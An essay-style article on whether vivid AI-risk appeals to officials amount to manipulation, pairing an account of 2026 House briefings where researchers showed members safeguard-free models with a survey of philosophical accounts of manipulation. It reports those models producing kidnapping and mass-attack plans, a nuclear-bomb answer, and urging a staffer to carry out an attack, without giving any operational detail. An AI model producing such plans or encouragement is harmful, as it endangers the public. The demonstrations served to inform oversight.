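# Emotionally vivid AI risk appeals to officials: legitimate persuasion or manipulation

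## What vivid AI risk appeals are and how they reach officials

Vivid AI risk appeals present the dangers of artificial intelligence to government officials in concrete, personal or frightening terms. Researchers, campaigners, AI companies and bereaved families make them in hearings, private briefings and public statements. Supporters think officials cannot weigh a risk they have never pictured, while opponents consider the appeals fearmongering. According to Hallas (2026), in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, President Donald Trump has largely treated concern about AI as fearmongering.

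### The House demonstration of April 2026

On 22 April 2026 the Homeland Security Committee of the US House of Representatives held a closed-door session in which members typed questions into AI models without safeguards. Mainstream chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude normally refuse to help plan violence, but these models did not. The presenters came from the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that the Department of Homeland Security funds. In a Politico report, *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI*, Nickel (2026) called them department researchers and officials, but the presenters NCITE (2026) lists are academics and students. Nickel also wrote that the briefing was for all House lawmakers, while NCITE later described it as a showing for the committee's 33 members.

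Members worked at laptops with a researcher or student beside them. The models came from American and foreign developers, and the organisers concealed their names. Reporters received the results of a test NCITE had run beforehand, in which its researchers asked two models to plan an attack that would harm as many people as possible at the America 250 celebration, due in Washington that summer. The model with safeguards refused, and the one without them produced step-by-step instructions.

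The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino of New York, asked one of the models for a way to kidnap a fellow member of Congress. He told reporters that it replied in less than three seconds and covered how to find the target and the best places to act. Gabe Evans of Colorado said the models had even answered a question about making a nuclear bomb. August Pfluger of Texas called the session "very scary" and wanted guardrails to keep children safe. Andy Ogles of Tennessee, who chairs the cyber subcommittee, stressed how easily anyone could get the tools and said that "Congress is light years behind," according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Members told reporters that the session had made regulating AI feel more urgent. These remarks don't show whether the models' answers would have worked.

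NCITE returned on 1 September to repeat the exercise for members, staff and other federal employees. NCITE (2026) reports that a congressional staffer obtained a plan for a terrorist attack that day and then typed, "Should I do this?" The model told the staffer to go ahead. Pedro Allende, an under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, said of the format that "seeing is believing" and that typing the question oneself is "irreplaceable in the eyes of a congressperson."

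### Demonstrations, testimony and warnings

The House session was a demonstration, a staged display that lets an official observe something an AI system can do under set conditions. Garbarino saw for himself that the model would answer, but he had to take most of the context on trust, such as how the presenters had picked the models and how much the text would help a kidnapper who already had a search engine.

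Victim testimony, by contrast, describes real harm that has already happened. Someone whom an AI product has harmed, or a relative, tells legislators about it, and the the feeling this arouses is as likely to be pity or anger as fear. A single case shows that such harm can happen, but not how often, and it often leaves unclear how far the product was the cause. Individual cases can still leave a visible mark on legislation. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 1119, which requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain crisis protocols and parental controls and to undergo outside child safety audits. The law is known as Adam's Law, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

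A warning of catastrophe rests on argument and on the standing of the person giving it, because the event has not happened and nobody can show it or testify to having lived through it. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said in a viral post that the two companies were "gambling with our lives." That same month, Trump dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax." Officials sometimes raise the subject themselves. At a House roundtable six days before the NCITE session, Eli Crane of Arizona asked the assembled experts whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction." Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us," and then urged the government to fund AI safety research seriously. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep.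 Dave Min, 2026) reports the exchange.

These types of appeal can overlap. Garbarino's question cast a member of Congress as the victim before an audience of members, which gave a technical display some of the personal force of testimony. Appeals also change as people retell them. In June Garbarino told Punchbowl News, a Capitol Hill newsletter, that an unspecified model had shown a detailed plan to kidnap a lawmaker "in 30 seconds." Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026) relayed this as one of the uses that Anthropic had demonstrated for Claude Mythos, its most powerful model at the time. If Garbarino was recalling the April session, as seems likely, then within about two months the story had kept the kidnapping and added Anthropic's name, but omitted the most important condition, that the model had no safeguards.

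### Vividness, affect, salience and scope insensitivity

Four terms from psychology recur in arguments over these appeals, and one everyday case can illustrate them all. A fire guts a kitchen, and the family next door walks past the blackened window every morning.

A *vivid* message is concrete, personal, sensory or close at hand, rather than abstract or statistical. Most researchers use a definition from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) quotes them as defining vivid information as information that holds attention and excites the imagination because it is emotionally interesting, concrete, and close in time, space or sensory experience. Experimenters typically make a message vivid by replacing a scientific diagram with a photograph, or statistics with a personal story.

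*The Affect Heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2012) defines *affect* as a felt quality of "goodness" or "badness," which a person may or may not notice. The affect a message arouses can be much slighter than fear. *Affect Risk and Decision Making* calls it a "faint whisper of emotion" and gives the example of how quickly a feeling comes with the word "treasure" or "hate." People use this feeling as information when they decide. In the family's case, it is the small unease that now comes with lighting the stove.

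*Salience* is how much a fact stands out when someone judges or decides. When the family next has money to spend on the house, they will think of fire at once and not of the loose banister, although the banister may be more likely to hurt someone. Vividness is one cause of salience; others include repetition and a place at the top of a briefing note. The kidnapping answer in the NCITE material was what members talked about afterwards. NCITE also reports that more than 5,000 of these fully unguarded models now exist, up from none in 2023, and that each is free to download and no one can trace it once it is on a laptop. For a legislator deciding what to regulate, that count probably matters more than any one answer, but it is far less memorable.

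*Scope insensitivity* means that the value someone places on a harm or benefit rises much more slowly than the number of people it affects. If the family would give about the same sum to a fund that protects 200 homes as to one that protects 20,000, it is insensitive to scope. Some advocates base their case for vivid appeals on this tendency. They argue that if officials undervalue very large harms, stirring their emotions might bring their concern closer to the true size of the danger. How strong the tendency is and whether vividness corrects it are empirical questions that need separate treatment.

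### Who the officials are

"Officials" here means legislators and their staff, ministers and other heads of departments, and civil servants. CivAI, a Californian nonprofit, builds personalised simulations of AI-enabled fraud and disinformation. It has presented to legislative staffers in Sacramento, employees of the federal standards institute, a multistate group of lawmakers, and police officers in the Washington area, according to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*. CivAI says it has given more than 100 briefings since 2023, counting those to both government and civil society.

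Most discussions of manipulation are about consumers or patients. The family with the loose banister will suffer from its own mistake, but an official decides for other people, so an appeal that misleads one legislator can harm thousands who never heard it. The official can do this harm by allowing a real danger or by imposing a burdensome rule against one that never existed. Spencer Overton, a law professor, told the April roundtable that constituents are "trusting you, the person that they voted for," to protect them.

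Officials also have very little time. While that roundtable met, other members of Congress were debating surveillance powers, a war with Iran and the funding of the Department of Homeland Security. When Anthropic gave the Homeland Security Committee a live demonstration of Mythos in May, the committee's senior Democrat and both leaders of its cyber subcommittee could not attend. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that one of them was to get a summary from staff. In early September, during a week of new revelations about AI systems escaping control, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) described politicians as "swamped" with matters other than passing AI bills, and the Senate as still in recess. Advocates therefore have a respectable reason to be vivid, since a dull warning may get no hearing. But a member with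 so little time may also remember the striking part and never return to the qualifications.

Lawmakers also depend on outsiders to understand AI. Garbarino estimated in June that 95 per cent of House colleagues "don't understand what the hell's going on," and Don Bacon of Nebraska did not know that unguarded models of this kind existed until he tried one in September. People in that position can judge whether a presenter seems competent, but they can seldom check the content. This matters more for lawmakers than for voters, who are often no better informed but do not write the law.

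The outsiders officials depend on want different things. The day after the NCITE session, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave the same committee's staff a classified briefing on their new models. The future of both companies' products depended partly on what Congress did next. Opponents of regulation were also warning that state rules would stifle innovation and help China. Even fear of AI can lead to different policies. Pfluger left the April session asking for guardrails, while a committee aide left the May one convinced that federal agencies urgently needed the most advanced American models. This competition gives officials some protection, because one visitor may contest another's claims. Crane's question about destruction got a dissenting answer within minutes, but a demonstration in which a laptop produces a kidnapping plan does not include an opposing view.

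### The question, and two others near it

A vivid appeal about AI can help an official see a risk accurately, but it can also manipulate the official. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion. Rational persuasion means giving people what one takes to be good reasons and letting them weigh those reasons. On most accounts, manipulation works by trickery, by pressure or by interfering with a person's response to reasons, though philosophers disagree about which of these is essential. On many views, a sincere expert who is wrong can also leave an official with a distorted picture without manipulating anyone.

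An appeal can be both true and manipulative. Suppose a presenter tries fifty questions on an unguarded model, gets forty-nine useless replies, and shows a legislator the fiftieth, unaltered, as if it were typical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) allows that someone who presents only accurate information might still manipulate through the choice of what to include.

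The use of emotion does not settle whether an appeal is manipulative either. The same entry gives the example of graphic pictures that warn people about smoking, or about using a phone at the wheel. It is far from clear that such pictures manipulate anyone, even if viewers already know the facts. A driver who knows the accident figures and feels nothing about them has arguably not fully understood them. If so, a legislator who is frightened by a frightening fact may be responding to it correctly, and the fear is not evidence of manipulation.

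Whether an appeal is manipulative is often confused with whether it is wrong. The encyclopedia entry separates these questions with the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. This is clearly manipulation, but most people would think it justified. Many philosophers therefore treat manipulation as at most *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that other moral reasons may outweigh its wrongness. An advocate who believes AI could kill millions might admit to manipulating a senator and still claim to have acted rightly. That defence would need its own argument, and it would not rebut the charge of manipulation.

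In experiments, vivid messages are on average modestly more persuasive than plain ones. Blondé and Girandola pooled 43 experiments, with 7,575 participants, that compared the two. The vivid messages shifted attitudes by 0.31 of a standard deviation more than the plain ones, and intentions by 0.39 more. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the first figure means that about 62 per cent of the vivid group scored above the plain group's average. Results varied, and in some experiments vividness backfired, perhaps because it distracted people from the argument. Many of the participants were students, so the figures are only a rough guide to how legislators would respond.

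One pair of experiments in their review deserves more notice from people who organise briefings. Participants rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but the vividness did not change their attitudes any further. Allende's confidence that typing at the keyboard is irreplaceable is the same kind of rating, as are the members' remarks on leaving the room. By the end of September, Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. This is weak evidence against the April session, which was a House event about a narrower danger, but it shows that reported alarm does not always lead to a change in the law.

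## What makes an influence manipulative

Philosophers agree on many examples of manipulation but not on a definition. Everyone counts Iago as a manipulator, because he uses hints and a misplaced handkerchief to convince Othello that his wife is unfaithful. Most people would also count a teenager who nags for a phone until a parent gives in, though the teenager deceives nobody. Finding one definition that fits both cases is hard, and finding one that can also be sensibly applied to a frightening but true message is harder.

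For example, a briefer wants a minister to back a bill that would require developers to get a licence for powerful AI models. Midway through their meeting, he plays a two-minute clip in which a tester asks a model without safeguards how to attack a crowded railway station, and the model writes a plan. The exchange is real and unedited. The clip frightens the minister, and she backs the bill the next day.

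The briefer has not coerced her. Whether he has rationally persuaded her depends on how strictly we define the term. In *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, Mitchell and Douglas (2024) give four conditions that together are enough for rational persuasion. The speaker brings the listener to adopt an attitude, does so only by giving reasons for it, and intends all of this, and the listener adopts the attitude because she recognises those reasons. They count only reasons that the speaker states outright, so showing a friend an informative video about smoking does not qualify, and neither does showing the clip. They made the conditions strict to pick out cases that nobody would dispute, so someone who shows a video is not necessarily a manipulator.

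### Bypassing reason

Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, finds that the most popular account describes manipulation as influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reason. The clearest case of bypassing would be a subliminal message that made people buy a drink without thinking about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that such methods work nearly as well as people imagine, but if they did, they would clearly be manipulative. Nothing like this happened to the minister, who could watch, doubt and ask questions. But by this test, the nagging teenager and nearly everyone else people ordinarily call manipulative would not be manipulative either.

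A looser definition counts any influence as manipulative if it affects a decision through something other than reasons. The briefer is harder to defend under this definition. If the minister had read a transcript of the same exchange a week earlier and stayed undecided, then she learned nothing new from the clip, and seeing and hearing the exchange moved her.

Blumenthal-Barby (2012) used the graphic smoking pictures mentioned earlier as an objection to this looser definition. A photograph of a diseased lung gives no new information to a smoker who already knows and believes the death rates. It influences that smoker non-rationally, through disgust and fear, yet it does not seem manipulative. The looser definition fails because it counts every non-rational influence as manipulative. The clip is the same type of case, at least for a minister who has read the transcript.

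A defender of the definition could reply in several ways. They could use "manipulation" as a neutral word and say that the photograph manipulates smokers without wronging them. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, they would then have to say what separates wrongful manipulation from the harmless kind. They could instead widen "reason" to include some emotional responses, so that the photograph counts as rational persuasion. But then the definition would no longer help anyone tell which emotional appeals are manipulative, which was the original question. Or they could reject the intuition that the photograph isn't manipulative. In *Manipulation*, Sunstein includes frightening cigarette warnings in a list of puzzle cases, along with an accurate but menacing campaign advertisement, and asks which of them are manipulative.

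Still, the objection seems right that arousing fear with a picture is not enough for manipulation, though some frightening pictures may manipulate. Much of the intuition probably rests on smoking being as dangerous as the photograph suggests. If a government printed the same lung on boxes of tea, most people would change their verdict, even though the picture would work through the same disgust.

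Cohen adds that people constantly influence each other without argument, for example by smiling at a clerk to get better service or dressing well for an interview. The sentence "Go on, do as you said!" can be a command, a plea or a taunt, depending on the speaker's tone. If tone counts as bypassing reason, all speech is manipulation. A briefer who read out the transcript instead of playing the clip would still have to choose a tone of voice.

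### Hidden influence and hidden intent

Perhaps an influence is manipulative when it is hidden from its target. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as "hidden influence", meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Their account is most convincing for framing effects. Some evidence suggests that patients agree to an operation more readily when they hear that 90 per cent survive it than when they hear that 10 per cent die, and that few notice the wording is affecting them. The account also explains why manipulation seems to threaten autonomy, since people can't reflect critically on an influence they haven't noticed.

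The minister knows that the clip is frightening and that the briefer chose to play it, so on this account frightening her is not in itself manipulative. Other parts of the meeting may be, because she may not realise that he put the clip after twenty dull slides to heighten the contrast, or that he had a less alarming one on the same laptop. The main counterexamples to this account are overt tactics such as guilt trips, which the target usually recognises, and nagging, which can hardly be done in secret.

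Radim Belohrad (2019) holds that what manipulators hide is their intentions, and that they always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Gregory Whitfield (2020) similarly requires methods that obscure the influencer's intentions and make them deniable. This fits Iago, whose plan would fail if Othello knew what he wanted. On this view, whether the briefer manipulated the minister with the clip depends on how he introduced himself. He did if he presented himself as a neutral technical adviser while working privately for the licensing bill, but not if he said he came from a campaign and asked for her support, however he chose the clip.

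In *Manipulation in Politics*, the philosopher Noggle (2021) tests these views on the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American presidential election. It showed a small child counting just before a nuclear explosion, and insinuated that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. Viewers could see that it appealed to fear and that it aimed to turn votes against Goldwater, yet it is a standard example of political manipulation. Whitfield sometimes makes only the weaker claim that manipulators need "plausible deniability". Noggle asks in reply to whom the denial must be plausible, and why whether the advertisement was manipulative should depend on whether its makers could pretend not to want votes.

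### Interfering with the response to reasons

Manipulators often need their targets to think. Iago, for example, relies on Othello to draw inferences from his hints. Several philosophers surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia therefore describe manipulation as something that damages or misdirects reasoning. Jason Hanna (2015) suggests that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that affect the target's deliberation "for the worse". Massimo Renzo (2025) holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those people fail to do what they have reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason.

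Applying either view requires knowing how the clip affected the minister's thinking. If she used to dismiss the misuse of AI as science fiction and now weighs it alongside other risks, her deliberation has improved. Her deliberation has got worse if the clip stopped her from asking what licences would cost, or whether they would affect a model that anyone can already download. On Renzo's view, showing that the bill was good does not clear the briefer, since he may have led her to back it for a bad reason.

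Moti Gorin gives the most detailed version. He holds that manipulation "deliberately fails to track reasons", and Cohen sets out his definition in full. One person manipulates another by influencing them deliberately and without coercion, when one of four conditions also holds:

1. The influencer believes that the target lacks sufficient reason to do the thing. The briefer, for instance, thinks the licensing bill is useless.
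2. The influencer believes that the target has sufficient reason, but is not moved by that reason himself. The briefer thinks the bill is sound, and promotes it only because his firm would sell the paperwork.
3. The target's reason does move the influencer, but he deliberately leads the target to act on a different one. The briefer supports licensing because he fears that people will lose control of future models, and he shows an attack plan because ministers respond to terrorism.
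4. The influencer uses a means that does not reliably track reasons, such as background music chosen for its effect.

The most realistic of these cases is the briefer who fears loss of control but shows a terrorism clip. He is sincere, tells no lies and believes the bill is good for everyone. But he has chosen which of the minister's worries to play on and hasn't mentioned his own.

Gorin's own example best supports his account. Jacques believes in God and thinks he would have no reason to live without God. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, presents him with the strongest arguments for atheism he can find, hoping that Jacques will end his life, and Jacques does. The arguments are powerful and Jacques reasons well, so nothing has bypassed or damaged his reasoning. James still manipulates him, and Gorin can explain this by James's motive.

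Cohen objects to the definition because a friendly pat on a discouraged colleague's shoulder does not track reasons either, yet nobody would call it manipulative. He also describes David, who hopes that Dina will bring a friend to a party and truthfully tells her that useful people will be there. Cohen considers this manipulative if David sought her out knowing that she was fond of him, but not if she had asked for his advice. The four conditions don't cover who started the conversation, though it seems to matter a good deal, and it may also matter whether the minister asked for a briefing. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises another difficulty, that "reasons" can be moral or prudential, objective or subjective. A clip might shift a minister's attention from her reasons as a politician who wants re-election to her reasons as a holder of public office.

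### Trickery

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) starts from the idea that a manipulator tries to lead someone astray. He pictures belief, desire and emotion as three levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to those that are true and relevant. Desires should follow what a person believes she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and make facts stand out only as much as their relevance warrants. In his view, someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person's levers away from these ideals.

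This account is especially useful for judging vivid appeals because even a true statement can violate its ideals for attention and emotion. In Noggle's example, Jill is afraid of layoffs at work. While she and her partner Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, he reminds her of the layoffs so that anxiety will make her easier to pressure. The reminder is true but irrelevant to the decision. A briefer who played the station clip while the minister was deciding on a rule about hiring software would be doing the same thing.

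For Noggle, an influence is manipulative if it pushes someone away from what the speaker thinks is the right response. Someone who describes starving children in Rwanda in vivid detail, so that a listener will give their suffering the weight the speaker thinks it deserves, is not manipulating the listener but engaging in what Noggle calls "non-rational counselling". Two briefers could therefore show the same clip to the same minister and only one of them be manipulating her. The first thinks she takes misuse too lightly and wants her to worry as much as she should. The manipulator thinks misuse is a minor problem but wants to frighten her because frightened ministers are more willing to sign things. Noggle's account explains the case of the smoking photographs better than any account based on bypassing does.

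However, the account is hard to apply. To judge the briefer, one must know how worried he thinks the minister ought to be, how worried he thinks she already is, and how much he expects the clip to change that. Noggle admits that an outsider can seldom know this. In his later article, Noggle adds that dozens of people may work on a political message, and they may disagree about whether its reasons are good. The same would be true of a demonstration prepared by a whole research centre.

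Anne Barnhill (2014) adds to this account that the target must fall short of the ideals in ways that are typically or probably not in her self-interest. This condition suits cases of swindling, but it fits officials badly, because a minister who signs a popular but useless law may benefit from it even if it leaves other people worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a woman whose friend manipulates her out of returning to an abusive partner. The friend's tactic serves the woman's interests but still looks like manipulation.

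Claudia Mills (1995) describes manipulators as knowingly offering "bad reasons, disguised as good". This fits the presenter who passes off one useful answer in fifty as typical. But it doesn't fit a person who sulks to get his way, because he offers no reasons, or James, who gave Jacques good ones.

Keith Dowding sets conditions for honest persuasion in a democracy. Speakers must appeal to reasons they accept, and must want to reach the truth or a real agreement more than they want to win. If they arouse an emotion, they must share it and feel it because of the same thing, and any emotion they express must be genuine. Noggle illustrates a breach of the emotion condition with a politician who fears that immigrants will become citizens and vote for the other party, but who gets voters to fear them as criminals. A briefer who fears loss of control over AI but shows officials a clip about terrorism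 fails in the same way. Dowding's conditions are strict, and he offers them as enough to rule manipulation out, so breaking one does not prove manipulation. For example, a lung specialist who has never smoked may properly frighten a smoker about his lungs, though she has no fear for her own.

Every version of the trickery account has a harder time with cases in which the target ends up with no faulty mental state. Cohen imagines a beggar who follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, then asks the father for money in front of his children. The father gives, in line with values he really holds, but Cohen thinks the beggar still manipulated him. A briefer who waited until the week after a real attack to ask for a meeting would be using the same skill. Some readers will consider both cases good timing rather than manipulation.

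### Pressure

The trickery account has difficulty explaining nagging and emotional blackmail because they work by making refusal unpleasant. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described this form of influence in a 1986 book on informed consent. In their example, a doctor lets a patient know that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but feels intimidated and takes it to stay on good terms. Refusing would have been awkward but not overwhelmingly hard. Faden and her colleagues place such cases between persuasion and coercion, and classify them as manipulation.

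The clip puts no such pressure on the minister, who can watch it and say no. The briefer could add some by mentioning that a reporter is waiting outside, or by asking for her answer in front of an audience that has just seen the clip. Cohen discusses a domestic version, in which a couple are still arguing about a camping trip when one of them asks the children who wants to go. The other parent sees what has happened but gives in because disappointing the children would be worse.

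Pressure cannot account for all manipulation, though. Someone who lists his preferred option first, because he knows that order affects choice, puts no pressure on anyone. The amount of pressure also doesn't distinguish manipulation from coercion. Cohen compares a gang member who threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes with a rich man who offers you a million dollars for them. The million may be much harder to refuse, but only the threat is coercive. Most writers on pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation. As early as 1978, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influence either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This definition covers more cases than either half alone, but it doesn't explain why people use a single word for both.

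### Mistakes, negligence and a cluster of features

Noggle's Mistake Account (2025) holds that all manipulation works by getting the target to make a mistake. In trickery, the mistake is a faulty belief, emotion or focus of attention. In pressure, it is *akrasia*, or acting against one's own better judgement. The worn-down parent, for example, knows that the phone is a bad idea but buys it to stop the noise. The minister makes the first kind of mistake if the clip leaves her more afraid than the danger warrants, and the second if she thinks the bill is bad but signs it to get the briefer out of her office. The account therefore covers both Iago's trickery and the teenager's pressure. The camping trip is the obvious counterexample, since the parent who gives in seems to have chosen sensibly.

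In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues instead that manipulation is negligent influence, in which the influencer does not choose a method for its potential to reveal reasons to the other person. A manipulator in this sense need not want to mislead anyone. If the briefer's office had tested six clips on volunteers and picked the one that shifted opinion most, without asking whether it would teach a minister anything, the briefer could believe every word of his case and still count as manipulative. This probably describes professional campaigning better than an account based on deliberate deception. But it also seems to count a customer who smiles at a clerk as manipulative, since he gives no thought to whether his smile reveals a reason for better service.

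Cohen concludes from these failures that the search for a definition may be misguided. He sees manipulation as a cluster concept, meaning that cases resemble the clear examples to varying degrees and no sharp line separates them from other kinds of influence. The features listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia include an intention to operate someone like a mechanism, getting into the target's head, exploiting a psychological weakness, a lack of transparency, effects the target does not want, and departure from what people expect in the setting. The clip scores low on several of these if a campaigner plays it at a campaign briefing. It scores much higher if a supposedly neutral official plays it, and higher still if he chose a railway station because he knew the minister had once lost a friend in one.

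This view explains well why the disagreement persists. It is less helpful in a disputed case, where each side can point to the features that suit it. It also counts as manipulation many acts that most people find harmless, such as soothing someone's insecurities to make conversation easier, and Cohen accepts that manipulation is not even typically bad. He and Noggle have since published replies to each other in a special issue of the Journal of Practical Ethics. For people who run briefings, Barnhill's 2022 suggestion may be more useful than a definition. She proposes identifying the particular feature that prompted the accusation and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem.

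### Faulty in fact, or in the speaker's eyes

Accounts of manipulation that refer to bad reasons or faulty emotions need a standard for what counts as bad or faulty. Noggle (1996) and Mills use the speaker's own view as the standard, while Hanna uses the facts. Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent about which standard applies.

Noggle gives two arguments. The first compares manipulation to lying. A person who asserts what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true, while an eccentric who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is not lying. The second is that a rule against manipulation is useless unless people can tell when they are breaking it. People can generally tell what they are trying to do, but nobody can be certain which facts are objectively relevant to a decision. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* adds that Noggle's definition avoids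 difficult debates about autonomy and practical rationality. One argument for Hanna's standard is that a minister misled by someone who is honestly mistaken is no better informed than one misled by a liar.

A campaigner might sincerely believe that AI has an even chance of killing everyone within ten years when the evidence supports a chance of one in a thousand. If she plays the clip, speaks with feeling and leaves the minister terrified, she has not manipulated the minister on Noggle's standard, because she was trying to cause the degree of fear that she thinks is right. Noggle accepts the uncomfortable implication that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not a manipulator either, though he says the racist may be doing something worse. On Hanna's standard, the campaigner does manipulate the minister if she intentionally used non-rational means and they made the minister's deliberation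 worse. Marcia Baron (2014) would ask whether the campaigner was reckless, because she thinks it is enough for manipulation that someone aims to get her way and is reckless about how she does it.

Noggle's verdict seems closer to what people mean by manipulation, since the word implies some guile. But it should not reassure the minister much. Sunstein observes that a person who sincerely says something false may be reckless or negligent without being a liar, and the campaigner may be at fault in the same way if she never checked her estimate. And if she tells the minister that the chance is nine in ten when she believes it is lower, she is lying about the number, even if she hopes to produce no more fear than she thinks the risk warrants.

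Suppose a lobbyist thinks the danger is nonsense, but his clip and arguments happen to be sound. By Noggle's standard he is manipulating the minister, because he is trying to make her believe something he thinks is false, but by a factual standard he isn't, because she ends up with true beliefs and a reasonable level of concern.

A different lobbyist knows that the danger is real and the arguments are good, but he doesn't care about the danger. He wants licences because they would burden a smaller rival. He isn't trying to lead the minister astray about the risk, so he does not seem manipulative under the 1996 account. He is manipulative under Gorin's account, because the reasons he gives are not the ones that motivate him. Klenk makes the same judgment about a politician who wins an election with good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about it.

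That verdict is hard to accept in general. Cohen points out that if a selfish motive is enough to make advice manipulative, and people nearly always have one, then nearly all good advice is manipulative. AI companies that warn governments about AI have money at stake in the response, and on Gorin's definition that motive alone could make an accurate warning manipulative. It seems more sensible to treat the motive as a reason to check the content, and to call a lobbyist manipulative only if he hides his interest from someone relying on him to be impartial.

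### When an argument wrongs the listener

Argument is not necessarily a safe alternative either. Mitchell and Douglas contend that rational persuasion can also be *pro tanto* wrong, because it can have features that people usually cite to explain why manipulation and similar influences are wrong. These include interfering with someone's ability to decide for herself, carelessly or deliberately causing her to make mistakes, and treating her as less than an equal. In their view, such features can make persuasion wrong even when it relies on good reasons, though its rationality is not what makes it wrong.

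James's arguments to Jacques are an extreme case. Cohen suggests a more ordinary one, in which a speaker presents a valid formal proof, expecting that his listener will not follow it and will be too embarrassed to say so. Noggle describes flooding someone with so much irrelevant information that she cannot concentrate on what matters. A briefer who replaced the clip with forty slides of test results could do either to a minister with fifteen minutes to spare.

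An observer would need different facts to judge these briefers under each account, and many of those facts concern the briefers' private thoughts.

| Account | What one must know about the appeal | Where the answer lies |
|---|---|---|
| Any non-rational influence | Whether the clip moved the minister by anything besides reasons | Her mind |
| Hidden influence | Whether she noticed how it was affecting her, or easily could have | Her mind and the staging |
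| Hidden intent | What the briefer wanted, and what he led her to think he wanted | His mind and how he presented himself |
| Hanna | Whether he used non-rational means intentionally, and whether they made her deliberation worse | Both minds and the facts |
| Renzo | Whether he meant to interfere with her response to her reasons | His mind |
| Gorin | Whether he thinks she has good reason to act, whether it moves him, whether he offered her that reason, and whether his method tracks reasons | Mostly his mind |
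| Noggle, 1996 | How worried he thinks she should be, how worried he thinks she is, and what he expects the clip to do | His mind |
| Barnhill | Whether the clip makes her fall short of the ideals in a way that typically harms her interests | Her mind and her circumstances |
| Mills | Whether he believes that his reasons are bad ones | His mind |
| Dowding (enough to rule manipulation out) | Whether he accepts the same reasons, shares the emotion on the same grounds, and would change his mind | His mind |
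| Pressure | What refusing would cost her | The setting |
| Mistake Account | Whether the influence works by getting her to misjudge the danger or act against her own judgement | Her mind and the facts |
| Klenk | Whether he chose the clip for its potential to show her reasons | His mind |
| Cohen | How many of the typical features are present, and how strongly | All of these |

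## When an emotion or a focus of attention fits the facts

Noggle's account of manipulation includes ideals for emotion and attention, so it assumes that there is a right amount of worry for a minister to feel. Ordinary judgements about manipulation rest on the same assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that making someone feel guilty about a plan may not be manipulative if the plan is seriously immoral, presumably because guilt is then appropriate. But if emotion always gets in the way of good judgement, the right amount of worry is none, and every frightening appeal leaves an official worse off. Philosophers have argued about whether emotion can help judgement since Aristotle, who seems at first to take both sides.

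### Aristotle's warped rule

Aristotle, in *Rhetoric*, complains that earlier handbooks taught speakers to stir a judge's feelings and neglected argument. He writes that it is wrong to move a judge to anger, envy or pity, and that "one might as well warp a carpenter's rule before using it." In his view, a litigant should only show whether the alleged event happened.

A carpenter uses a rule to check whether his work is straight. If he has bent the rule to match the work, their agreement proves nothing. The philosopher Jamie Dow reads the image this way in a 2015 book, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Passions and Persuasion in Aristotle's Rhetoric*. A speaker who has warped the jurors' judgment can't treat their verdict as a sign that he was right. Similarly, an advocate who frightens a committee into agreement loses a chance to learn whether the case was any good.

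Yet Book II of the same work explains how to arouse emotions. Aristotle defines fear as pain or disturbance at a mental picture of some destructive or painful evil in the future. The evil must seem close, since everyone knows they will die but few people worry about it until death is near. He therefore advises a speaker who needs a frightened audience to make them feel they really are in danger, by pointing out that the same thing has happened to stronger people or is happening to people like them. Garbarino's question about kidnapping a fellow member of Congress did much the same for his colleagues. Aristotle also thinks fear is useful because it "sets us thinking what can be done", as long as the situation does not look hopeless.

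The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* surveys scholars' attempts to reconcile these passages. In the early twentieth century, some scholars thought that the chapters had different authors, or that an inept editor had joined them. Sprute suggests that the opening chapter describes rhetoric in a well-ordered city, and the next one rhetoric under worse conditions. Rapp thinks Aristotle was attacking teachers who dealt mostly with emotion and used ready-made formulas that had nothing to do with the case. Dow goes further, arguing that the "pity" and "anger" of the opening chapter are stock routines rather than emotions, which a speaker could insert into any speech to soften up the audience. Making jurors angry by showing them what the defendant did is different, and keeps to the subject.

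Rapp and Dow still disagree about the role Aristotle gives emotion in persuasion. On Rapp's reading, emotion mostly helps a speaker's arguments reach hearers, while Dow thinks each means of persuasion must itself give hearers a good ground for conviction. A clip that only woke up a tired committee might be acceptable on Rapp's reading but not on Dow's.

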